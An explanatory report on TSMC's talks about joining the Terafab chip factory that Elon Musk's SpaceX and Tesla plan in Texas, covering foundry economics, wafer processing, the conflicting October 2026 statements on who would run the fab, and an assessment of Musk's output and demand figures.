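# TSMC's possible role in Elon Musk's Terafab chip factory

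## How contract chipmaking works, and who the parties are

Terafab is a very large chip factory, or fab, that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Grimes County, Texas. On 15 October 2026, C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), confirmed that TSMC was discussing joining the project and said it would have to run any plant it joined there. Earlier that month, Musk had written on X that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC would at most sublease part of it, according to ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). The two sides had not reached an agreement.

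A fab is a factory that makes chips on discs of silicon in ultra-clean rooms. It matters a lot who runs one, in part because of how the industry divides its work and what happens inside the building.

### Designers, foundries and firms that do both

*How microchips are made*, an introduction by the Dutch chip-printing machine maker ASML, sorts the industry into three kinds of business. Fabless companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips but own no factories. Foundries such as TSMC, GlobalFoundries and UMC make other companies' designs under contract. Integrated device manufacturers such as Intel and Samsung both design and make chips.

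Chip design and manufacturing are split mainly because fabs are so expensive. A modern fab costs many billions of dollars and has to run close to full to earn that back, which is hard if it serves one company whose sales vary widely from year to year. A foundry pools demand from many designers. TSMC says it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025.

A chip is designed for a particular foundry's manufacturing process. Each foundry publishes design rules for each of its processes (how thin a wire may be, how close two transistors may sit), and the customer's engineers lay out the chip to fit them. The customer then sends the finished layout to the foundry and usually pays by the wafer. Moving a chip to another foundry means redoing much of the layout, so customers commit years ahead. Foundries try to make it easier to move between their own processes. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan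 Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts that a coming process, A13, would keep its design rules compatible with those of its predecessor, A14, so that customers could reuse their work.

### From wafer to chip

A wafer is a thin, polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes how a fab processes one. First, a machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the surface. Another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. In the next step, lithography, light passes through or reflects off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and the machine's optics shrink that pattern onto the resist. In the most common type of resist, the areas exposed to light become soluble and wash away, leaving a stencil. Etching,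 with gases or chemical baths, then cuts the pattern into the exposed material. At some layers, another machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which gives the transistors, the chip's tiny switches, their electrical properties. The rest of the resist comes off and the cycle starts again.

This cycle repeats many times. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML, and each must line up with the others to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The whole process takes hundreds of steps according to ASML's introduction and thousands according to Li, probably because they count steps differently. Instruments inspect and measure the wafer along the way, because a mistake at one layer ruins everything above it. A speck of dust can do the same, so most chipmakers allow no more than ten particles of 100 to 200 nanometres per cubic metre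 of cleanroom air, compared with about 10,000 particles in a clean modern hospital.

After adding the last layer, the fab tests the chips electrically, and a diamond saw cuts the wafer apart. A packaging plant mounts each working chip on a small baseboard that carries signals in and out, then covers the chip with a metal lid that spreads the heat. Chips for artificial intelligence usually need advanced packaging, a more elaborate process that joins several chips, often processors and memory, into one unit. Packaging can take place in a different building, country or company from the earlier steps.

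Lithography gets the most attention of these steps because it determines how small the features on a chip can be. The first chipmakers drew patterns by hand, but anything that touched the wafer scratched or dirtied it. Works in Progress recounts that in the 1950s, scientists at Bell Labs and others working for the US military realised that light could print the pattern without contact. Shorter wavelengths print finer detail. The newest machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers reserve them for the most critical layers and use older deep-ultraviolet machines for the coarser ones.

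ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and each costs more than $150 million, according to Evertiq's *Zooming in on the machine that prints microchips* (2025). The current model handles 230 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, or about 165,000 exposures in a month of nonstop use. If a process used EUV for 20 layers, an illustrative figure, one machine could serve roughly 8,000 wafers a month. A fab that took in 100,000 wafers a month would then need at least 13 machines, or about $2 billion of equipment for one kind of step.

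Anyone who wants to make the most advanced chips in volume must therefore buy from ASML. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all do, so the machines alone cannot explain why one of the three gets better results than another. TSMC will not start using ASML's next generation of EUV machines, which print even finer detail, until 2030, and on the October call Wei denied that adopting them later than competitors was a disadvantage, 张 reported in *台积电法说会* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Any chief executive would probably have said the same, but the largest foundry has deliberately bet that skill with older machines can beat having new ones early.

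### Nodes, wafer starts, yield and ramp

A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named by a nominal size such as 3 nm or 2 nm. The size once matched a real dimension on the chip but is now just a label, so one company's "2 nm" may differ from another's in speed or density. TSMC calls its 3 nm and 2 nm processes N3 and N2. The leading edge means the newest nodes in volume production, which in 2026 is the 2 nm class. Wei told analysts in July that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new node such as A14, build the capacity and reach high-volume production.

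The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production in a month. A wafer can take about three months to process, so chips come out well after the starts that produced them. Wafer starts also don't measure how many of the finished chips work.

That share is the yield. It matters because a bad wafer costs as much to process as a good one. If a hypothetical wafer costs $20,000 and carries 60 large chips, an 80% yield gives 48 working chips at about $417 each, and a 40% yield gives 24 at about $833. So one fab can supply twice as many working chips as another with the same buildings, tools and wafer starts, at half the cost per chip.

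New fabs and new nodes start with low output and usually poor yield. The period in which both rise to their planned levels is called the ramp. TSMC's 2 nm process was ramping in 2026. It brought in 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8% in the third, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. A ramp is expensive even for an experienced company, because the equipment costs the same however little it produces. TSMC expected this one to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods) in the second half of the year.

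### The companies

TSMC, based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, is the largest foundry, and its customers include Nvidia and Apple. Most of its fabs are in Taiwan, and it has pledged $265 billion for plants in Arizona.

TSMC makes over 90% of the world's most cutting-edge chips, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 15 October 2026. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the global "pure-play" foundry business, the making of chips under contract, at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TrendForce's figure includes older nodes as well as new ones, and excludes chips that companies such as Intel make for their own products.

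The 90% figure applies to leading-edge production, but the report does not specify which nodes it covers, and it probably describes the 3 nm and 5 nm generations better than the 2 nm class. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while it expected TSMC's first only in the third. TSMC therefore has competitors at the newest node, though they are small there, and reaching the market first does not mean they make most of the devices.

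Intel, the American processor company, has long made chips that it designs itself and now also seeks foundry customers. It joined the Terafab project in April 2026. Samsung Electronics of South Korea is a leading maker of memory chips. It also runs a foundry business, for which it has been building a fab in Taylor, Texas.

Tesla makes electric cars and is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus. It designs its own AI chips and has relied on Samsung and TSMC to make them. SpaceX builds rockets and satellites, and wants chips for data centres in orbit. Since February 2026 it has included xAI, which develops the Grok AI models. Neither company has yet operated a leading-edge fab.

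In April, just after Intel had joined Terafab, Wei said that Intel and Tesla were both customers of TSMC, but he also called Intel a "formidable competitor", according to TrendForce's *TSMC on Terafab* (2026).

Musk launched Terafab in March 2026 as a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX (Carlson and Grush, 2026). He wants to make processors and memory and package them under one roof, at a scale that would supply cars, robots and satellites. The first phase costs $16.8 billion, according to *Everything’s bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026). Tesla is building a much smaller research fab at its Austin factory as a precursor.

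### The five parts of a fab project

A fab project has five parts, and different parties can take them on. In Taiwan, TSMC does more or less all of them itself.

A fab starts with land and a building, along with a cleanroom, power and water. The owner can lease out all or part of these, which is what Musk's remark about subleasing concerns. A finished building still needs equipment before it can produce chips. By October 2026, TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab and was installing equipment, and it expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

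The tools are the machines for lithography, deposition, etching and other steps. Outside suppliers sell them to any company that can pay and wait for delivery. Tesla's team had contacted Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research, three of the largest toolmakers, by April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EMSNow's *TSMC on Terafab*. TSMC has been converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to produce 3 nm chips, which shows that the tools alone don't determine the node.

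Much of it is in the process recipe, which is the order of the steps and the settings for each (such as temperatures, gases, exposure doses and times), together with the design rules that customers follow. One company can license a recipe to another. Musk said in April that Terafab planned to use 14A, an upcoming Intel process, so his plan already assumed that the recipe would come from outside.

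The fourth part is the staff who run the fab. They keep the tools within tolerance, trace defects to their causes and adjust the recipe as they learn, which raises yield as production ramps up. This part is hard to separate from the recipe because people cannot run a process without learning how it works. A foundry that let another company's engineers operate its newest node would therefore be teaching them its process.

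The last part is the right to the output. A company can secure chips for years ahead by contracting for a share of a fab's capacity, without owning any of the other four parts. According to the same Bloomberg report, Samsung proposed such a deal to Tesla, with additional capacity at Taylor instead.

In an ordinary foundry contract, TSMC owns the building, the tools and the recipe, employs the staff, and sells the output to the customer. Terafab could divide these roles in many other ways, and Wei left most of them open. Asked whether TSMC would own and operate the fabs, he answered that various forms of cooperation were possible but that TSMC must operate the fab. 黃 (2026), in *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？*, took this to mean that TSMC wants control of operations regardless of who funds the fab or how the parties divide the shares. The following sections call this the operating condition, and it concerns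 only the staff. With "build and run", Musk claims both the building and the staff, so the two public positions conflict over whose staff run the fab, but not necessarily over who owns it or who gets the chips.

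## What TSMC and Musk said about Terafab in October 2026

### The first reports and Musk's reply

At the start of October, independent technology journalist Tim Culpan reported on Culpium, the platform he founded, that TSMC was considering working with Terafab. The Taiwanese site NOWnews credited him with the story on 4 October, and by then Musk had confirmed that the two sides were talking. Press reports of 2 and 3 October said TSMC might help run Terafab or might build its own plant with Terafab as a large customer. DCD's *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC* also mentions earlier reports that TSMC was considering a chip manufacturing hub in Texas.

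Musk confirmed the talks in a post on X but did not announce a deal. On 5 October, Times of Oman's *TSMC in talks with Musk over potential role in Texas Terafab* (2026) described the discussions as still at an early stage.

It isn't entirely clear which of Musk's companies is negotiating. DCD and *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026) both name SpaceX. Wei later spoke only of "one of our customers", and in April he had called Tesla a customer. The two companies have different shareholders, so it would matter which one signed and paid for a contract.

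Musk gave a fuller statement a few days later. He rejected some observers' speculation that TSMC would own and operate Terafab and said his own companies would build and run it, according to a 7 October Reuters report cited in 박 (2026), *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*. The English-language accounts by ABC News and Duprey quote him directly only on building and running the fab. They paraphrase the rest, and the paraphrases differ in tone. In ABC News's account, TSMC could sublease part of Terafab "at most", which sounds like a limit. In 박's Korean version, TSMC could sublease some of the facilities if it wanted to, which sounds more like an offer.

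"Sublease" is also an odd word, because it strictly means a lease granted by a tenant rather than an owner. Taken literally, Musk's remark would mean that the company running Terafab rents the site from another party, perhaps Tesla or SpaceX, and would rent part of it to TSMC. He may have meant "lease", so the word doesn't show that the ownership structure is settled.

The word "run" was probably deliberate, though. Musk said at a Tesla fan event on 10 October that Terafab would modify standard chipmaking tools and build some of its own, and it could hardly do that without controlling the production floor.

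### Wei's answers on 15 October

TSMC made its first public comment on Terafab during its third-quarter earnings call, when Wei acknowledged talks with Musk. Musk had confirmed the talks more than a week earlier, although *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) called Wei's answer the first public acknowledgment of them.

Wei brought up Terafab while discussing where TSMC might expand in the United States. He said TSMC was looking beyond Arizona and had sent teams to evaluate Texas. He added that TSMC was also "talking to one of our customers who is trying to build a fab", and named Terafab. According to Duprey, TSMC was checking whether it could use the fab's capacity.

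When an analyst asked about ownership, Wei replied, "We are still in discussion," and added, "Either way it would be possible." But he said the plant "must be run by TSMC". 박 reports that Wei also said the talks had not reached a firm conclusion.

The wording matters here because much of the coverage reached readers in translation, and the versions differ on three points.

The summary at the top of 张's report says TSMC is exploring whether it could use Terafab's "idle" capacity, but "idle" is almost certainly an editing slip. It would suggest that Musk had planned a bigger factory than he needed and was looking for someone to fill it. But the word is missing from the quotation of Wei further down the same report, where he refers only to the capacity concerned, and from Duprey's and 박's versions. Terafab also isn't built yet, so it has no idle capacity. The same summary attributes one remark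 to TSMC's chief executive and the next to its chairman, as if they were two people, when Wei holds both posts.

The versions also differ on how much Wei left open. In 张's Chinese version, Wei allowed for different forms of cooperation, which could include joint ventures, licences and much else. The English "either way" is narrower. It was his reply to a question with two possible answers, and most naturally means that TSMC might or might not own the plant. Wei neither ruled out nor mentioned more complicated arrangements.

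The third difference is the most important, and the English quotations do not resolve it. Duprey directly quotes only Wei's words "must be run by TSMC", and says in his own words that they refer to a Texas plant. ABC News also reports Wei as saying that a plant in Texas must be run by TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* applies the condition to Terafab, reporting that TSMC would have to manage the fab to take part. 박 reports Wei as saying that TSMC must operate the fab directly whatever form the cooperation takes. The condition could therefore apply to any plant TSMC has in Texas, to the part of Terafab that TSMC uses, or to Terafab as a whole. Only the last is completely incompatible with what Musk had said.

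The second reading, that TSMC must run whatever part of the factory it uses, is the most plausible. Wei was answering a question about capacity that TSMC might use, and he had no obvious reason to claim control over production lines that TSMC wouldn't use. This reading also fits how TSMC works elsewhere.

Headlines also overstated or understated how advanced the talks were. Tom's Hardware wrote of "negotiations", ABC News said TSMC was "open to collaborating", and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) said TSMC was evaluating the possibility of cooperation. Wei's own words support little more than "talking" and "still in discussion".

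### Where the two statements conflict

The table compares the two men's positions. Neither announced a contract or specified a site for TSMC's share of the work, a process node, a wafer volume, a price, an ownership share or a date.

| Point | Musk, early October | Wei, 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| State of the talks | Under way, no deal | Under way, no conclusion |
| Who builds | Musk's companies | The customer "is trying to build a fab" |
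| Who owns | Not stated outright, but TSMC would at most be a tenant | TSMC or another party |
| Who runs it | Musk's companies | TSMC |
| Who gets the chips | Not stated for any part that TSMC rents | TSMC may use the capacity, but Wei did not say for which customers |

Wei described Terafab as a fab that the customer is trying to build, and he did not ask for TSMC to take over construction, so he and Musk don't disagree about who builds it. They need not disagree about ownership either. If TSMC can accept a plant it doesn't own, it can in principle accept Musk as its landlord.

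The remaining conflict is over who runs the fab. Musk said "the fab", in the singular, and claimed all of it. Duprey concludes that Wei directly contradicted him. That is right if both were talking about the same building and production lines, but Musk's remark about subleasing allows another reading. A tenant normally runs the space it rents. If TSMC rented one hall at Terafab, installed its own tools and employed its own staff there, it would run its fab, and Musk's companies could still say that they had built the complex and ran the rest of it.

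But Musk did not say that a tenant would have this freedom. He might have meant that TSMC could rent space while his engineers kept access to the tools and the process, or that his staff would run the lines for TSMC. Wei's condition would rule out the second arrangement and probably much of the first. The two statements are therefore compatible only if "part" means a part that TSMC controls, and neither man has said publicly that it does.

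Manufacturing processes are another reason TSMC and Intel would probably need separate production areas if both took part, whatever Musk and Wei agreed about management. Musk's plan already relied on Intel's 14A process, and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in October that Intel would continue the cooperation. TSMC is unlikely to run a competitor's process, or to bring its own newest one onto lines where Intel engineers work.

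TSMC and Musk could also disagree over whose chips to make, though neither Wei nor Musk raised this as a dispute. Wei mentioned Terafab while explaining how TSMC might expand for its large American customers, most of which are not Musk's companies. If TSMC used a rented hall to make chips for Nvidia or Apple, Musk would collect rent but might get few of the chips he is building the factory for. If it made only Musk's chips there, the hall would do little for TSMC's other customers.

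Wei's condition was probably not a polite refusal. He named Terafab without needing to, left ownership open, and said on the same call that TSMC had "no intention to leave food on the table for others". According to 박's headline, Wei drew a line with Musk, which is fair, but the line applied to one term of a possible deal. 박 also reports that chipmakers worry about know-how passing to a customer that could become a competitor, and that many people interpret Wei's condition as reflecting this worry. Wei did not mention it on the call.

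### After the call

A week later, neither side had publicly changed its position. On 22 October Duprey contrasted the same two statements and reported no new terms. He linked Musk's interest in Terafab to SpaceX's need for AI chips. On SpaceX's second-quarter results call, Musk had said he expected "a very small percentage" of Nvidia's graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, in the following year. That earlier remark helps explain why Musk kept talking to TSMC while insisting that his own companies would run the plant.

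By early December 2026, the two sides do not appear to have announced an agreement, and neither Musk nor Wei appears to have withdrawn his claim to run the fab. They may have made progress in private. Several weeks of public silence is normal for a project of this size, so it is weak evidence either that the talks had failed or that a deal was close.

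## Musk's case for building and running Terafab himself

Musk argues that his companies must build their own chip factory because he expects them to need far more AI chips for cars, robots and orbital data centres than TSMC, Samsung and other suppliers are willing to make. A factory that he paid for and TSMC ran would ease that shortage just as well. To justify running it himself, Musk claims that his engineers could design and make chips faster if they controlled the whole building.

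### From a shareholder meeting to a launch event

At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said that even the best case for his suppliers' production was "still not enough", according to Sherwood News. He had in mind at least 100,000 wafer starts a month per fab, or 1 million for a complex of ten, according to EVwire. All of TSMC's fabs together had about 1.42 million wafer starts a month in 2024, according to Neowin's *Elon Musk wants to build "Tesla terra fab" for AI*. That total includes many older nodes, so Terafab would almost certainly be larger than TSMC's leading-edge business was then.

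Later that month, at an investor conference held by the fund manager Ron Baron, Musk said TSMC and Samsung had told him that a new fab takes five years to reach production, which he called "an eternity", according to a transcript by The Singju Post. He praised both companies and accepted that they were going as fast as they could by their own standards. But he said that without a very big fab, a lack of AI chips would limit how many Optimus robots and self-driving cars Tesla could make.

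On Tesla's earnings call of 28 January 2026, Musk said he expected chips to become a constraint in three or four years. He proposed "a very big fab that includes logic, memory and packaging, domestically", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026). His second motive was geopolitical risk, according to *Citing 'Geopolitical Risk,' Elon Musk Reiterates Tesla's 'TeraFab' Chip-Building Effort* (Shaikh, 2026). A fab in Texas could keep working if a conflict cut off Taiwan, but so could TSMC's plants in Arizona and Samsung's in Taylor. This risk is therefore more a reason to make chips in America than a reason for Musk to make them.

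In *Elon Musk*, a February interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk, in effect, why the suppliers don't just build more. Musk said he had asked TSMC, Samsung and the memory maker Micron to build faster and had offered to guarantee that he would buy the output. He was fairly sympathetic about their caution, saying that people who have spent 30 or 40 years in the memory business have seen boom and bust ten times and remember trying desperately to avoid bankruptcy.

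This is probably the best part of his case. A chipmaker that builds too much is left with an empty fab that cost billions. If it builds too little, its customers lose sales while its own fabs stay full. A customer who expects much more demand than its suppliers do will therefore struggle to persuade them to build enough, and may have to take the risk itself. A purchase guarantee only partly solves this, because the buyer might be unable to pay in the kind of slump the supplier fears.

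In the same interview he dismissed partnering with existing fabs because their output was too small. He had changed his mind by April, when Intel joined.

At the launch in Austin on 21 March, Musk thanked his suppliers and said he would buy all the chips they could make. He then said, "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," as Carlson and Grush quote him. He also set a much larger target than before, a terawatt of chips a year.

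### What a terawatt of chips means

Musk said at the launch that the world makes about 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year. That is 2% of his goal of one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts).

A gigawatt of chips means enough chips to draw a gigawatt of power when running. The unit is useful for planning data centres and satellites because the power supply, cooling equipment and solar panels have to match the chips' power draw. In the interview with Patel, Musk assumed that a chip of the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure draws 1 kilowatt. On that assumption, 100 million such chips make 100 gigawatts, and a billion make a terawatt.

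But watts measure how much electricity a chip uses, not how much computing it does. Musk has said that AI5, Tesla's next chip, will do two to three times as much work per watt as Nvidia's chips when running a trained model. If so, his companies would need fewer watts for the same work. The wattage also depends on which equipment is counted. Musk told Patel that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors need roughly a gigawatt of generating capacity, or about 3 kilowatts each, once networking, storage, cooling and a reserve are included. He did not say at the launch whether his terawatt was for the chips alone.

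The 20 gigawatts is also a rough figure. In February, Patel put the world's total AI computing at 20 to 25 gigawatts. A month later, Musk gave nearly the same number for what the world makes in a single year. The total and the annual output can be close in an industry that grows very fast. If the world actually made 40 gigawatts a year, Musk's 2% would become 4%, which would hardly affect his argument.

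Musk's claim that all the fabs on Earth make only about 2% of what he needs was more misleading, because most of them make other things, such as chips for phones, laptops and cars. At 1 kilowatt per chip and 60 large chips per wafer, 20 gigawatts of AI chips would take about 330,000 wafers. TSMC starts that many in roughly a week. It could not switch them all to AI chips, because many of its lines run older nodes. Still, the bottleneck is leading-edge production and the memory and packaging that go with it, a much smaller problem than a fiftyfold shortage of fabs.

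Musk projected 100 to 200 gigawatts of chips a year for use on Earth and the rest, up to a terawatt, for satellites, according to Tom's Hardware. The United States uses about half a terawatt of electricity on average, so each year's chips would add demand equal to about twice American consumption. Musk doesn't think anyone could build power plants that fast, so he wants to run most of the chips on solar power in orbit. The target still stood in October, on a schedule he called "very aggressive", according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

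### How many wafers and how many chips

The most widely reported output figures are inconsistent. Electrek's *Tesla and SpaceX announce $25B 'Terafab' chip factory* reports that full capacity would be 1 million wafer starts a month and that Musk plans to make 100 to 200 billion AI and memory chips a year.

A million wafer starts a month is 12 million wafers a year, so each wafer would have to carry about 8,300 to 16,700 chips. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, which leaves roughly 4 to 8 square millimetres per chip, even with no waste at the edges. A large data-centre processor is about 800 square millimetres. The table shows what different chip counts imply for 12 million wafers and a terawatt.

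| Chips a year | Chips per wafer | Area per chip | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 83 | 850 mm² | 1,000 W |
| 100 billion | 8,300 | 8.5 mm² | 10 W |
| 200 billion | 16,700 | 4.2 mm² | 5 W |

The top row almost exactly matches the chip Musk had in mind in February, which would be as big as one exposure allows (about 860 square millimetres) and would draw a kilowatt. The investor Steve Jurvetson also gave a figure of about 1 billion AI chips a year in a blog post on the launch, *T͢E͢R͢A͢F͢A͢B͢ Launch on the Moon* (2026). EVwire had reached the same number in November by assuming 50 to 100 chips per wafer.

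The figures of a terawatt, a billion chips and a million wafers a month are roughly consistent, but the wafer figure is low because round wafers waste space at the edges and some chips fail. With 60 chips per wafer and an 80% yield, a billion working processors a year would take about 1.7 million wafer starts a month, not counting wafers for memory.

Musk gave neither a chip count nor a wafer count in the launch broadcast. The wafer figure comes from the shareholder meeting. The figure of 100 to 200 billion chips comes from Baron's conference a few days later, where Musk said in passing that it would be great if TSMC and Samsung could supply "100, 200 billion AI chips a year". Tom's Hardware took the number at face value and noted that it exceeded anything the industry could produce. Wccftech reported the remark as "100 million to 200 billion", which suggests that listeners weren't sure what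 he had said.

He most likely meant millions. At a kilowatt each, 100 to 200 million chips would draw 100 to 200 gigawatts, the range he later projected for use on Earth. He may also have mixed up chips and watts, since 100 gigawatts is 100 billion watts.

Counting memory chips could also explain the number, but it would not fit the figure of 12 million wafers a year. A large AI processor comes with dozens of memory chips stacked beside it, so a billion processors might need as many as 100 billion of them. Each memory chip is around 100 square millimetres, and a wafer holds only a few hundred, so Terafab would need well over 100 million wafers a year. A billion processors a year, already an ambitious target, is the more useful figure for judging the plan.

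### One building and custom tools

Musk wants his own staff in charge for engineering reasons. At the launch he described a fab in Austin with all the equipment to make, package and test logic chips and memory, and to make lithography masks. Engineers could make a mask, use it to make a chip, test the chip, change the design and make a new mask without leaving the building. In most of the industry, a design passes from the designer to a mask shop, a fab and a packaging plant, often at different companies, and each handover adds transport and waiting. Musk said he knew of no other place in the world that could do all these steps in one building, and he expected this setup to improve designs about ten times as effectively as anything else. He also wanted to use the fab to try "wild and crazy things".

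The idea is sensible, but the shared building probably matters less than Musk suggests. A wafer spends much of its roughly three months in a fab waiting for machines that are busy processing others, and moving the mask shop next door doesn't shorten that wait. A small fab with few wafers, whose engineers can put experiments first, could be much faster. The gain would therefore come largely from control of the schedule. That is a good reason for Musk's companies to run a research fab, but a weaker one for them to run a mass-production fab, where every interruption for an experiment reduces output. Musk was describing the small Austin plant, although Terafab would also make and package its chips under one roof.

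Specialization could give the large factory a different advantage. Musk clarified after the launch that there would be two fabs, according to Construction Dive. S&P Global's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin* explains that each would make a single chip design, one for cars and robots and the other for space. TSMC has to schedule thousands of different products, while a fab with only one could adjust every step to suit it. But if that product sold badly, the fab would have nothing else to make, a risk that foundries avoid by serving many customers.

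At the Tesla fan event on 10 October, Musk said his engineers would modify standard machines to process more wafers and build custom ones wherever a bottleneck appeared, 박 reports. He said he had seen no custom equipment when he visited TSMC's and Samsung's fabs, and that Tesla was very good at making its own. In February he had compared the approach to that of the Boring Company, his tunnelling firm, which bought an existing boring machine, learned to dig with it and then set out to design a much faster one.

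If a process used extreme-ultraviolet light for 20 layers, Terafab would need about 120 of ASML's machines to start a million wafers a month, at a cost of more than $18 billion. Modifying each machine to run 20% faster would reduce the number needed by about 20, saving about $3 billion and the time spent waiting for ASML to build them.

But TSMC and Samsung have the same incentive to speed up their slowest steps, and they have had decades to do it. A visitor also can't see much, because a standard machine may run with settings and parts that the chipmaker and the toolmaker worked out together over years. When Patel asked about the process knowledge of thousands of specialists in Taiwan, Musk agreed that he would need competent people but replied that most engineers don't have PhDs, which doesn't address the specialists' experience.

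Musk was also asked in February whether China's failure to match TSMC worried him. He blamed it on China's lack of ASML's machines, but Intel and Samsung have the machines and are still far behind TSMC as foundries.

Musk said at the October event that he had no idea yet how to make microchips, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：尽管现在不懂造芯片，但Terrafab工厂或能做得比任何人都好* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. He expected his companies to learn to make them better than anyone else, though he said it might take several more years. He had told Patel earlier that "we could just flounder in failure."

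Musk's plan for custom tools is the part of his case that conflicts most directly with Wei's operating condition. A fab run by TSMC could supply him with more chips, be located in America and even make only his designs, but he could not expect TSMC to let his engineers rebuild the machines on a line whose yield it was responsible for.

### What his companies have made for themselves before

Musk's best evidence that outsiders can beat an established industry is SpaceX. Its engineers made rocket boosters reusable when many people thought this impossible or uneconomic, and by the launch event they had landed boosters more than 500 times. He also cites xAI's data centres. When xAI could not get a gigawatt of power quickly enough in Memphis, its staff connected many gas turbines, ran into permit problems in Tennessee and built a power plant across the border in Mississippi. This is good evidence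 that his companies could put up the shell of a fab quickly and supply it with power, but weaker evidence that they could achieve good yields.

Musk's record in chips is mixed. Tesla designs the processors in its cars, and it also tried to develop its own system for training AI models, called Dojo. Musk told Baron's audience in November 2025 that Dojo had not been on course to compete with Nvidia and that the AI5 programme had been "in bad shape" as well. He merged the two and kept buying Nvidia's chips for training. Stopping a weak project may have been the right decision, but his companies don't always outdo their suppliers, even at design, the part of the business they know best.

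Tesla's battery cells are probably the closest comparison to a fab, because making them also requires a delicate process to work at very high volume. In September 2020 Musk announced a new cell, the 4680, and a "dry electrode" method that would halve costs. He said production would reach 10 gigawatt-hours within a year and 3,000 by 2030. Electrek, in an openly hostile article, says the dry electrode took six or seven revisions and years longer than promised, and that Tesla had reached an estimated 2% of its original volume goal by March 2026.

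Electrek does not say which goal its 2% figure refers to. If it is the one for 2030, then 2% is 60 gigawatt-hours, six times what Tesla promised for the first year, and the deadline hasn't passed. The delays are harder to dispute. Tesla learned to make the cells, but it took much longer than Musk had said and never stopped needing outside suppliers. If Terafab follows the same pattern, it may eventually work, but not in time to relieve the shortage that is supposed to justify it.

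### Whether the demand will exist

Critics also doubt Musk will need so many chips, because his estimate relies on products his companies have barely begun to sell. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla was operating 500 robotaxis in January 2026 and that Musk was far behind on the self-driving promises he had been making for over a decade. That month, he said he expected Optimus to go on sale in 2027.

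At the launch, Musk predicted that worldwide production of humanoid robots would reach 1 to 10 billion a year, with Tesla making a large share. Barclays analysts expect a much smaller market. They put it at $2 billion to $3 billion today and between $40 billion and $200 billion by 2035, according to CBS News. Musk thinks an Optimus will eventually cost $20,000 to $30,000 to make. If robots sold for about that much, even $200 billion would buy only 7 to 10 million of them. If each had a chip as large as a data-centre processor, Tesla could supply the entire market with about 14,000 wafer starts a month, compared with the 100,000 that Terafab's first fab alone would have.

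Cars and robots therefore can't fill Terafab unless Musk is right about billions of robots, and most of the demand has to come from data centres. His case is stronger there, because SpaceX could rent out computing it doesn't use to other companies, as the big cloud providers, or "hyperscalers", do. He told Patel that SpaceX would go a step beyond them and become "hyper-hyper". His companies also already buy AI chips on a large scale. They aim to have 13 gigawatts of AI computing by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. That is nearly two-thirds of what he says the whole world makes in a year, but only 1.3% of a terawatt.

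However, Musk also argues that on Earth, electricity will run short before chips do. In February he predicted that by the end of 2026 chipmakers would be producing more AI chips than anyone could power. He thinks chips will become the main constraint only once data centres move into orbit. Reaching a terawatt therefore depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, as much as on any fab. Patel, the podcaster, estimated that 100 gigawatts would take about 10,000 launches a year, and Musk agreed. At that rate, a terawatt would take about 100,000 launches a year, or one every five minutes. The larger version of Starship that Musk described in March would cut that to about 50,000, which is still more than the 20,000 to 30,000 a year he gave as SpaceX's upper ambition. According to Longport, a different Patel, the chip analyst Dylan Patel, thinks that space data centres are premature and that electricity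 is not an absolute limit on Earth.

Musk also argues that he doesn't have to build everything at once. He wants to "make our mistakes at a small scale" in a little fab and then build a big one, which would be the first of ten, so he could stop after one big fab if demand failed to appear. But even one big fab, if it made only processors, would yield around 58 gigawatts of chips a year from 100,000 wafer starts a month, almost three times what Musk says the world makes now. The market will probably be much larger by the time a fab could open, so he might well find buyers. Many of them would have to be other companies, and most of those already buy their chips from TSMC or from TSMC's customers.

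## TSMC's case for running any fab it joins

On the October call, Wei gave no reason for the operating condition. Earlier in the year, he repeatedly told analysts that manufacturing skill takes years to build and that money can't replace it, which suggests an engineering reason. The trade press has also suggested that TSMC may want to keep its know-how from a customer that could become a competitor, and that it may simply have the bargaining power to insist.

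### What Wei said about newcomers in April and July

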